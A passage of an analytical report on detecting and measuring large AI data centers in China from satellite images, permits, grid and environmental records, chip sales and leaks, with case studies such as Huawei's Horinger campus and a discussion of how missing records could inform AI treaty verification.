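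No public evidence seems to have emerged since then that Yiwu received its Nvidia chips, and it has become less likely to get them. Nvidia described itself in its annual filing as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market, and Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware. A national plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years calls for domestic companies to supply at least 80 percent of core technologies such as chips, Fortune (2026) reports. Huawei and other Chinese chips are already in use at scale in the northwest, according to China Services Info.

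ChinaTalk's hardware comparison suggests that the Yiwu compound would need about 210 megawatts instead of 123 if its operators switched to Huawei's hardware and wanted the same computing power. So the documents could have been wrong about the chips but right that a large load was coming.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures sites

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a company announcement, the news, social media or an existing database. Its researchers first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, for example, from a *New York Times* report. They knew only that some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found new sites while studying neighboring ones.

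Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when a developer clears land and puts up buildings. Epoch AI buys commercial images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, to see details such as the number of fans on a cooling unit. Its researchers look for cooling equipment, a row of diesel generators and a substation. Developers in China often put the substation inside a building, as Huawei did in Gui'an, so cooling equipment is usually the better guide to a site's size.

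To estimate the power, the researchers identify the type of cooling equipment and measure its fans and floor area. A statistical model, which they built from the specifications of hundreds of products, converts these measurements into the heat that each unit can remove. They then calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total site power = IT power × peak PUE

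IT power is the power available to the computers. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better information.

At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and used the model to estimate that together they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, implies about 212 megawatts. Most estimates are less exact. By Epoch AI's own analysis, an estimate of IT power has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 300 megawatts, that range is about 215 to 420.

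Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building, which they realized was far too much for its size.

American permits can help catch such errors because they often list the number and power of a site's backup diesel generators. But permits can be out of date, and developers sometimes install much less backup power than the site's full load. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company publications, and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

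### Huawei's campus in Horinger

In November 2026, Epoch AI published its most detailed study of a Chinese site, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Huawei's campus, in the Horinger New Area near Hohhot, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The study excluded the northern zone because its roofs have far fewer cooling towers, too few for powerful AI chips. A count based on floor area alone would have included those buildings.

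That left four buildings with an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, the limit for inland hubs, they would draw about 343 megawatts from the grid.

The images also contained clues about whether the buildings were running. One showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when the blades move while the satellite is recording different colors. Cars parked outside were another sign. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were operating and that the fourth would probably open by December.

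Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used Huawei's own material and a local government notice, neither of which is a grid record, for details that the images couldn't show. Huawei's material indicated that the campus uses "hypernode" servers, which Huawei designed mainly for training and running large models. The notice reported in September 2026 that the fourth building had completed its acceptance filing.

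Epoch AI's page for the site lists only 170 megawatts of IT power now, and 216 once the fourth building opens. Epoch AI multiplies capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area (76 percent of 286 megawatts is 217). This adjustment is less reliable than the count of cooling towers, because Huawei's AI buildings could be much fuller or emptier than the area's average.

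The number of chips is even more uncertain. Outsiders could not see them, so Cottier and Bye inferred the chip models from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips went into service four months after they were sold. They estimated that there were about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

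The power used per unit of computing also varies between sites. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent at Horinger but only 1.8 at VNET's campus in Ulanqab, although Epoch AI thinks the 910C is the main chip at both.

Transformer capacity would be an independent check on the power estimate. A load of 343 megawatts needs about 361 MVA of firm capacity at a power factor of 0.95, which is almost exactly what three 180 MVA transformers can provide with one out of service. Huawei filed environmental reports for its substations in Gui'an, so it may have done the same in Horinger. If the Horinger reports showed a firm capacity of only 200 MVA, the estimate from the cooling towers would probably be too high, unless the grid company also supplied the campus from a public substation.

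It isn't clear how Epoch AI first learned of the campus, but finding it can't have been difficult. An official ceremony marked the start of work in October 2023, 20 months before the first building began operating. Epoch AI then got the size and timing from the images.

### Coverage in China and the United States

Epoch AI's list covered 86 sites in September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*, and 96 by late November, with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Texas had 14 of these, and Ohio and Virginia had seven each. Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. Together, Horinger and VNET's campus have 391 megawatts running, less than 3 percent of the total for the 96 sites.

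Epoch AI may have found few sites in China partly because its project began with American ones. The project also leaves out planned data centers until construction starts, so most of Ulanqab's signed projects wouldn't qualify. For China, Cottier and Bye searched across the major hubs and examined several of the largest candidates in depth. They think only VNET's campus and another Huawei site, in Wuhu, are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Because they searched the hubs, they could have missed a site in Datong or Xinjiang.

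Working from abroad also causes practical problems. The student project *Design Studio* tried to map the Zhangjiakou hub zone and found misaligned streets and blurred areas around data centers on Google's maps. Baidu's maps were often more accurate but gave few details about individual sites. Some Chinese websites and databases didn't open from outside China. The students ended up combining satellite images with policy documents, much as Epoch AI does.

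SemiAnalysis claims much broader coverage, with a database of more than 1,000 Chinese facilities totaling over 24 gigawatts (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). The firm says published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15, partly because most primary sources are in Chinese and the biggest tenant, ByteDance, is a private company. The database identifies tenants building by building, which almost none of the grid or environmental documents do. But SemiAnalysis sells access to it, so most outsiders can't check how the firm found each site.

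Official electricity statistics suggest that even this list is incomplete. The NEA's 2025 total for computing centers equals an average load of 19.4 gigawatts. To use that much, the facilities in the database would have had to run at 80 percent of their 24-gigawatt capacity, or 67 percent if that figure excludes cooling. Everlyn and colleagues describe high vacancy rates, so the NEA is probably counting many server rooms that are missing from the database.

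### Visits, job advertisements and leaks

Envision's campus in Ulanqab, which the company calls Galaxy, shows how much an outsider can learn when the owner wants publicity. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reported that Envision calls it the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility. SemiAnalysis analysts toured it in September 2026. *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes its electrical equipment and cooling in detail and reports that Envision is building all four phases for two internet companies.

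The visit also provides a check on Envision's environmental report of December 2025, which gave the first phase a load of about 160 megawatts. Tan and colleagues put the finished phase at 120 megawatts of IT power, which would mean a site load of about 144 megawatts at a PUE of 1.2. The environmental report's figure was only 11 percent higher, so an outsider could have estimated the phase's size quite accurately from one public document eight months before Envision delivered it.

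DeepSeek's planned data center in Ulanqab, which became known through job advertisements, is closer to a quiet project. It could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

TechNode (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the project, DeepSeek intended to use its Huawei chips in Ulanqab to answer users' requests and had no current plan to train models on them. A substation document wouldn't show how the chips would be used. However, DeepSeek has advertised for staff in Ulanqab, so it isn't trying very hard to hide its presence there.

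### How much warning the known sites gave

The table compares an early public sign of each site with the start of operation.

| Site | Early public sign | Start of operation | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yiwu compound | Investment approvals, late 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Huawei, Horinger | Official ceremony, October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months |
| VNET, Ulanqab | Signing ceremony, March 2024 | July 2025 | 15 months |
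| Envision, Ulanqab | Government filing, January 2025 | August 2026 | 19 months |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | Job advertisements, April 2026 | Late 2027 or early 2028, as planned | about 20 months |

Most of the start dates are estimates. For VNET, Epoch AI assumed that the company needed three months to install equipment after finishing the first building. Envision's date is the date it delivered the first phase, and its tenants may have switched on their servers later.

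An attentive outsider could also have had these warnings. Epoch AI published its Horinger study 17 months after the first building there began operating.

Judging by the available accounts, Yiwu is the only one of the five sites that outsiders clearly found through documents. At Horinger, documents helped confirm and date a campus that Huawei and the local government had already announced. Envision's filing and environmental report existed before the campus opened, but there's no sign that foreign analysts used them to find it. No grid company record provided the first clue in any of these cases.

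### Sites whose builders want secrecy

None of the five builders seems to have tried hard to hide its site. Huawei, VNET and Envision welcomed publicity. The operators in Yiwu avoided reporters, but they had already named their chips in documents that Bloomberg could obtain.

Builders' openness biases any estimate of how often outsiders find computing sites. Suppose China had 20 large sites that their builders promoted and five that their builders kept quiet about, and outsiders found 18 of the promoted sites and none of the others. The two promoted sites they missed might soon appear in the news, and their list would look nearly complete even though it left out all five unpromoted sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or databases, although it expects this to happen less often with large ones.

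Physical evidence of a large data center is harder to suppress than publicity about it, and Epoch AI argues that the huge chillers at these sites make them difficult to hide. But analysts still have to look in the right place, and in nearly all the known cases an announcement or news report had already narrowed the search to a county or a smaller area.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese documents can expose sites that nobody promotes abroad. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates security threats, used government documents from 2024 and 2025 to study data centers that support the surveillance of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. One contract described equipment that tracks the movements and meals of students at a vocational school. C4ADS also found that China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary, which runs at least four data centers in the region, provides services to organizations designated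 as military or intelligence agencies.

Local officials will evidently publish a contract even when it is sensitive abroad. But a school's surveillance system needs far less power than a large AI cluster, and these officials may have seen nothing to hide. A central government that wanted to conceal a 300-megawatt site could exempt it from publication.

Counting chips avoids some of the bias, because the count starts with production instead of known sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Horinger has about 105,000 of them. VNET's campus would have about 162,000 if it uses only that model, and Huawei's Wuhu site might have about as many as Horinger. That would leave roughly 535,000 chips elsewhere.

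At Horinger's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, they would need around 800 megawatts of IT power, or nearly a gigawatt with cooling. Many are probably in small data centers, and some may not be in use yet, but the remainder is large enough for three more sites of 300 megawatts. The count covers only one model and doesn't include smuggled Nvidia chips.

A blind test would better show what documents reveal. Researchers could choose a province, search its public records without using news reports or company announcements, and list every site that appears to draw more than 100 megawatts. Someone else could then compare the list with satellite images of the whole province. The test would cover only sites with public records, but it would show how many of them an outsider can find without first hearing about them from the builder.

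## Missing and misleading signals

Public records don't cover every large computing site. Secrecy rules keep some projects out, and other sites may not appear because they need little new grid equipment. Readers abroad can no longer open some of the documents that do exist. The records can also suggest more computing load than there is, because many data centers that appear in them never open or stay mostly empty.

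### Secret and military projects

All five substation reports from Datong, Ulanqab and Gui'an predate China's new Ecological and Environmental Code. The legislature passed the Code on 12 March 2026, to take effect on 15 August (Wang, Shan and Lu, 2026, *In Depth*). It absorbs ten laws, including the Environmental Impact Assessment Law, according to the official explanation of the draft. Developers must still file environmental reports, and they face penalties if they don't or if a report contains serious omissions or false information.

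Under the older laws, developers of projects with major environmental effects had to consult the public unless state rules required secrecy. Environment bureaus had to publish full reports, minus any state secrets and trade secrets, and a 2013 guide from the environment ministry extended this to the shorter forms that 220-kilovolt substations need. The Code is largely a compilation, so it probably keeps these exceptions. China's planning law similarly requires governments to publish the urban plans they approve, except for content that other laws keep from the public. Secret projects in Inner Mongolia also skip the separate energy review, so one secrecy decision could remove most of a site's public documents.

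The armed forces have their own environmental rules. Xi Jinping signed a new set in 2024, whose 50 articles cover military facilities, activities and equipment, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military environmental protection* (2024). The Code lets the State Council and the Central Military Commission continue to write such rules. A data center on a military base would therefore probably go through a military review, and its report would not appear on a local bureau's website.

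The 2021 Military Installations Protection Law counts both "military information infrastructure" and military power lines as military installations, so a base's data center and the line that feeds it could have protected status. A 2017 draft regulation would have given similar protection to data centers at weapons research and production companies if officials put them on a special list. Even as a draft, it shows that the government considered some company data centers sensitive enough to protect.

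Military and intelligence agencies can also use a commercial operator, as C4ADS found in Xinjiang. Secrecy would hide the customer, but the data center's substation and energy documents could look like those of any other commercial site, so an outsider counting large loads could still find it.

Even a secret site might leave evidence in the public grid. If the grid company had to expand a nearby public substation to supply 300 megawatts, it would need an environmental report, which officials might not classify. The new capacity would be hard to explain by other demand in a small network like Alxa's, but it would seem normal in Ulanqab, where dozens of data centers are under construction.

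### Power plants and old factories

A site that generates its own power may never apply for a large grid connection, but it needs fuel or a lot of land. At 50 percent efficiency, a gas plant producing a steady 300 megawatts burns about 500 million cubic meters of gas a year. Supplying that much gas takes a substantial pipeline, and the exhaust makes the plant itself subject to the environmental rules. Gas turbines are also visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists explains that they are larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks.

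A data center supplied directly by an existing coal plant would be less obvious, because the chimneys and fuel deliveries are already there. The plant would send less electricity to the grid. A steady 300-megawatt load uses about 216 million kilowatt-hours a month, so the drop would be clear in a city like Nantong, which posts the monthly output of named plants. But weak demand or a long repair could cause the same drop. A data center located at a power plant also doesn't necessarily get its electricity from that plant. Guangzhou's grid plan, for example, includes substations for the data centers at the Huangpu power plant.

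Old factories cause a similar problem. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 13,500 kilowatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 200,000 tonnes a year draws around 300 megawatts. If it closes, its lines and substation remain. Under the Power Supply Business Rules, a new customer can take over an existing connection at the same address and capacity, and the grid company keeps the record of the transfer. A government office may have no new line to approve, and the city's total electricity use might hardly change. In the United States, xAI put its first Colossus data center in a former appliance factory in Memphis.

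Converting the smelter to a data center would still leave some evidence. A data center is a new project, so it normally needs an investment filing and an energy-conservation review. Its owner has to install cooling equipment that no smelter has. Much of the smelter's electrical equipment would be useless to a data center because it supplies direct current to furnaces, and replacing the high-voltage transformers could require a new environmental report. An outsider looking only for new power lines would miss the site, but might find it by also reading filings and energy reviews.

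### Websites that don't open abroad

Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, measured how many Chinese government websites outsiders can reach. In November 2025, he requested all 13,508 official sites through home internet connections in 14 countries and territories. He could open 91 percent of them from Shanghai, about two-thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and fewer than half from anywhere else.

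Most of the failures were probably not deliberate. Nearly 40 percent of the requests from abroad timed out, probably because of poor connections between China's main internet gateways and local servers. Brussee estimates that up to 1,420 sites, or 10.5 percent, deliberately block foreign visitors. He connects this blocking to officials' worries that foreigners could combine many harmless documents into something sensitive, which is what an outsider looking for computing sites tries to do.

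Government websites in Anhui, which contains the Wuhu hub zone where Huawei has a data center, have consistently blocked foreign visitors since October 2022. Parts of Inner Mongolia's regional government also block them, which may affect access to environmental reports for Ulanqab because these appear on regional-level websites. Ningxia's websites had few time-outs despite the region's distance from the coast, so records for Zhongwei should be easier to open.

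Blocks on foreign visitors can be temporary. Jiangxi shut them out of its provincial websites in early 2025 but had let them back in by November. Restrictions may have spread since then. Li (2026), in *China's 'Reverse Firewall'*, reports that the websites of the natural resources and housing ministries had become unreachable from many places abroad. Li writes for The Epoch Times, which strongly opposes the Chinese government, and doesn't name the specialists who tested the sites. If the report is right, outsiders have lost national sources on land and construction, though local offices may still publish their own.

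Someone inside mainland China can open nearly all these sites, but collecting the documents there and sending them abroad could be risky. In April 2023, lawmakers broadened the definition of spying and banned the transfer of any information related to national security, according to Reuters' *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023).

### Closed databases and deleted documents

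Company databases are the most serious loss, because outsiders need them to find out who owns an unfamiliar developer such as Huoshanyun. Taipei Times (2023) reported that two of the main ones, Qichacha and Tianyancha, had closed to users outside the mainland by May 2023. Wind, China's leading financial data provider, had blocked foreign users from seeing companies' shareholders and ultimate controllers, along with land sales in some cities. More than ten foreign customers told Bloomberg that the rest of Wind's data still worked. In November 2025, a third company database, Aiqicha, was turning away visitors from abroad with a notice on its website. The power exchanges' public register can partly replace these databases, but it covers only companies that buy in the market.

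CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut off foreign users from theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and the census on 1 April 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’*. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in beSpacific's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box*, reported that databases of patents and procurement documents were also restricted. Engineering theses sometimes describe real substations and local load forecasts, so they could have helped fill gaps in the published plans. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported that researchers had found ways to continue their work.

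Deletion is a separate problem. Brussee and von Carnap (2024), in *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, tested 3,863 links to official documents published in 2021. By July 2023, 22 percent no longer worked, mostly because the website had changed or didn't load. Only 2 percent of the links tested led to a working website that no longer had the document. Some of the missing documents may still be available elsewhere.

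Foreign attention can prompt officials to delete records. After researchers used local census data as evidence of human rights abuses in Xinjiang, at least three local governments took down their census reports and later reposted them without the sensitive sections. One was Hami, which includes Yiwu, the county at the center of Bloomberg's investigation.

Governments also publish less than they used to. The State Council, China's cabinet, released 88 percent of its policy documents in 2015 but only 68 percent in 2022. Energy seems to be among the subjects with the lowest publication rates, and prices among those with the highest. This fits the grid records, where tariffs are easy to find and project lists are not.

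The table shows how these restrictions affect the main records that an outsider would use.

| Record | Restriction since 2021 | Evidence of access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company ownership | Several commercial databases closed to users abroad | No sign that they have reopened |
| Statistical yearbooks | CNKI closed its copies to foreign users | Guangzhou's statistics bureau hosts its own |
| Tenders and contracts | Foreign users lost access to some databases | C4ADS published findings from 2024 and 2025 documents |
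| Environmental reports | Some government websites don't open abroad | Datong's bureau posted new reports in March and July |
| Power plans | Published versions often omit project lists | Both national plans for 2026–2030 came out |
| Electricity statistics | No known withdrawal of data center figures | The NEA published October's figures in November |

The records that give a site's power have therefore survived better than those that identify its owner. An outsider may find a 450 MVA substation within minutes but need days to find out who controls the company that built it.

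### Data centers that never open or stay empty

Chinese developers have announced far more data centers than they have filled. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* reports that local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data center projects in 2023 and 2024, and that a little over 150 were operating when *MIT Technology Review* examined the boom. Up to 80 percent of the new computing resources were unused. If the operating centers were of typical size, only about 6 percent of the announced capacity was in use. That figure is too low as a long-term estimate, because projects launched in late 2024 had had little time to open.

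Other sources describe a glut. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, published in May 2026, puts utilization at some western data centers as low as 20 to 30 percent, against an official target of more than 60, and says developers have halted several expansions. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a government research center's finding that privately held servers used less than 5 percent of their processors' capacity. These percentages don't correspond directly to electricity use, since a server that is switched on but idle still draws a good part of its full power. Electricity use by internet data services was up by more than a third in October 2026, so the glut may be shrinking.

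Ulanqab's figures allow a rough estimate of how much approved capacity becomes working load. Developers had started building 30 of the city's 34 approved projects, or 88 percent, by November 2026. Suppose they finish all 30 and the projects are similar in size. The data centers might reach 30 percent of their planned load, the figure Yue Hao gives for the northwest after five years, or 64 percent, the share of racks in use across Ulanqab. On those assumptions, between 26 and 56 percent of the approved capacity would become working load. A site approved for 300 megawatts would typically draw between 80 and 170 megawatts.

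The share so far is lower in Ulanqab, where the running load of about 1 gigawatt is 15 percent of the 6.6 gigawatts the city has approved. Some of that load belongs to older data centers that may not be among the 34. An outsider who counted every approval as a working site would overestimate the city's load by a factor of more than six.

The type of owner can help sort serious projects from doubtful ones. A property company with no customers is much more likely to leave a building empty than Huawei is, since Huawei makes its own chips. Officials are also trying to filter out the weakest projects. Tom's Hardware reports that new data centers are supposed to show purchase contracts and meet minimum levels of use. If officials enforce these rules, future approvals will be better evidence of a real load than those from 2023 and 2024.

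Dropping empty sites from the list would still be a mistake, because a site that was a false alarm one year could be drawing a large load the next. Sixth Tone points out that owners can refit idle data centers for new uses, and one new center in Zhengzhou was reportedly giving local technology firms free computing vouchers to attract them. An empty data center already has its buildings, substation and grid connection. If a company with a large stock of chips moved in, the load could rise by hundreds of megawatts within months, with almost no new grid documents.

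### Why most large sites should leave some trace

But local officials have strong reasons to publicize data centers. They want to raise their region's economic output, so they offer developers subsidies, cheap rent, tax breaks and housing support. Even Shaanxi, which has no hub, built 22 large data centers and three big data parks in the hope of joining the national programme, according to The Strategist. Xi has since criticized the rush, asking whether every province needs to develop AI and computing. Some officials may therefore publicize new projects less, but Ulanqab was still proudly announcing its totals in late 2026.

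A site is also harder to miss because several offices keep records of it. If an outsider had a 30 percent chance of missing each of four records (the investment filing, energy review, environmental report and tenders), and those chances were independent, the outsider would miss all four for fewer than one site in 100. The chances are not independent, because a blocked provincial website can hide several records at once. The calculation fails for a secret project, since one secrecy decision can remove all four.

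Even when a data center is kept secret, its data halls, cooling units and backup generators are still there, and the Federation of American Scientists finds that satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimeters show most of these features. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Datong covers about 14,000 square kilometers, so imaging the whole city once would cost at least $210,000. Free, less detailed images can first narrow the search to newly cleared land, but they would not help find a data center in a converted factory.

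The equipment argument is therefore more convincing for a government or well-funded institute than for one person with a laptop. It also depends on someone examining the images promptly.

### What a missing record can show

When a site is visible on a satellite image, a lack of documents about it can be evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often ordinary sites lack them too. In Datong, the environment bureau posts reports on other data center substations, so a large new site without one would be odd. In Wuhu, a search from abroad that found nothing would be weak evidence, because Anhui blocks foreign web visitors.

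One missing document is weak evidence that a site is secret, but four missing documents would justify a closer look. Suppose, for illustration, that one large site in 50 is secret and that an outsider can't find the environmental report for 30 percent of ordinary sites. If the report for a newly discovered site is missing, the chance that the site is secret rises from 2 percent to about 6 percent. If the filing, energy review and tenders are missing too, and all four are missing for just 2 percent of ordinary sites, the chance rises to about 50 percent.

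The outsider would have to rule out ordinary explanations before drawing that conclusion. The grid company may own the substation, the developer may have started building before its energy review, or the bureau may have removed the report after the comment period. The data center may also have opened years ago under another name.

Gaps in document serial numbers can also point to missing records. Brussee and von Carnap used them to measure how many policy documents went unpublished. If a government had released numbers 1 to 5 and 7 to 10, they inferred that number 6 existed. They also searched published documents for the titles of unpublished ones. Chinese environmental approvals usually carry serial numbers too, so a gap in a bureau's series at about the time construction began would suggest that the bureau had approved something without posting it. The missing approval could just as easily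 be for an unrelated project, so the gap would be useful only alongside other evidence.

None of this proves that a site trains AI models or breaks any rule. Secrecy might protect a weather center for the air force, and a developer with complete paperwork could still mislead people about its chips. An international agreement could make missing records more meaningful by requiring each country to publish certain documents for every large site. Baker and colleagues note that, in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could treat the refusal as a breach. Under a similar rule for documents, a 300-megawatt site without the required records would be a violation even if nobody knew what its computers were doing.
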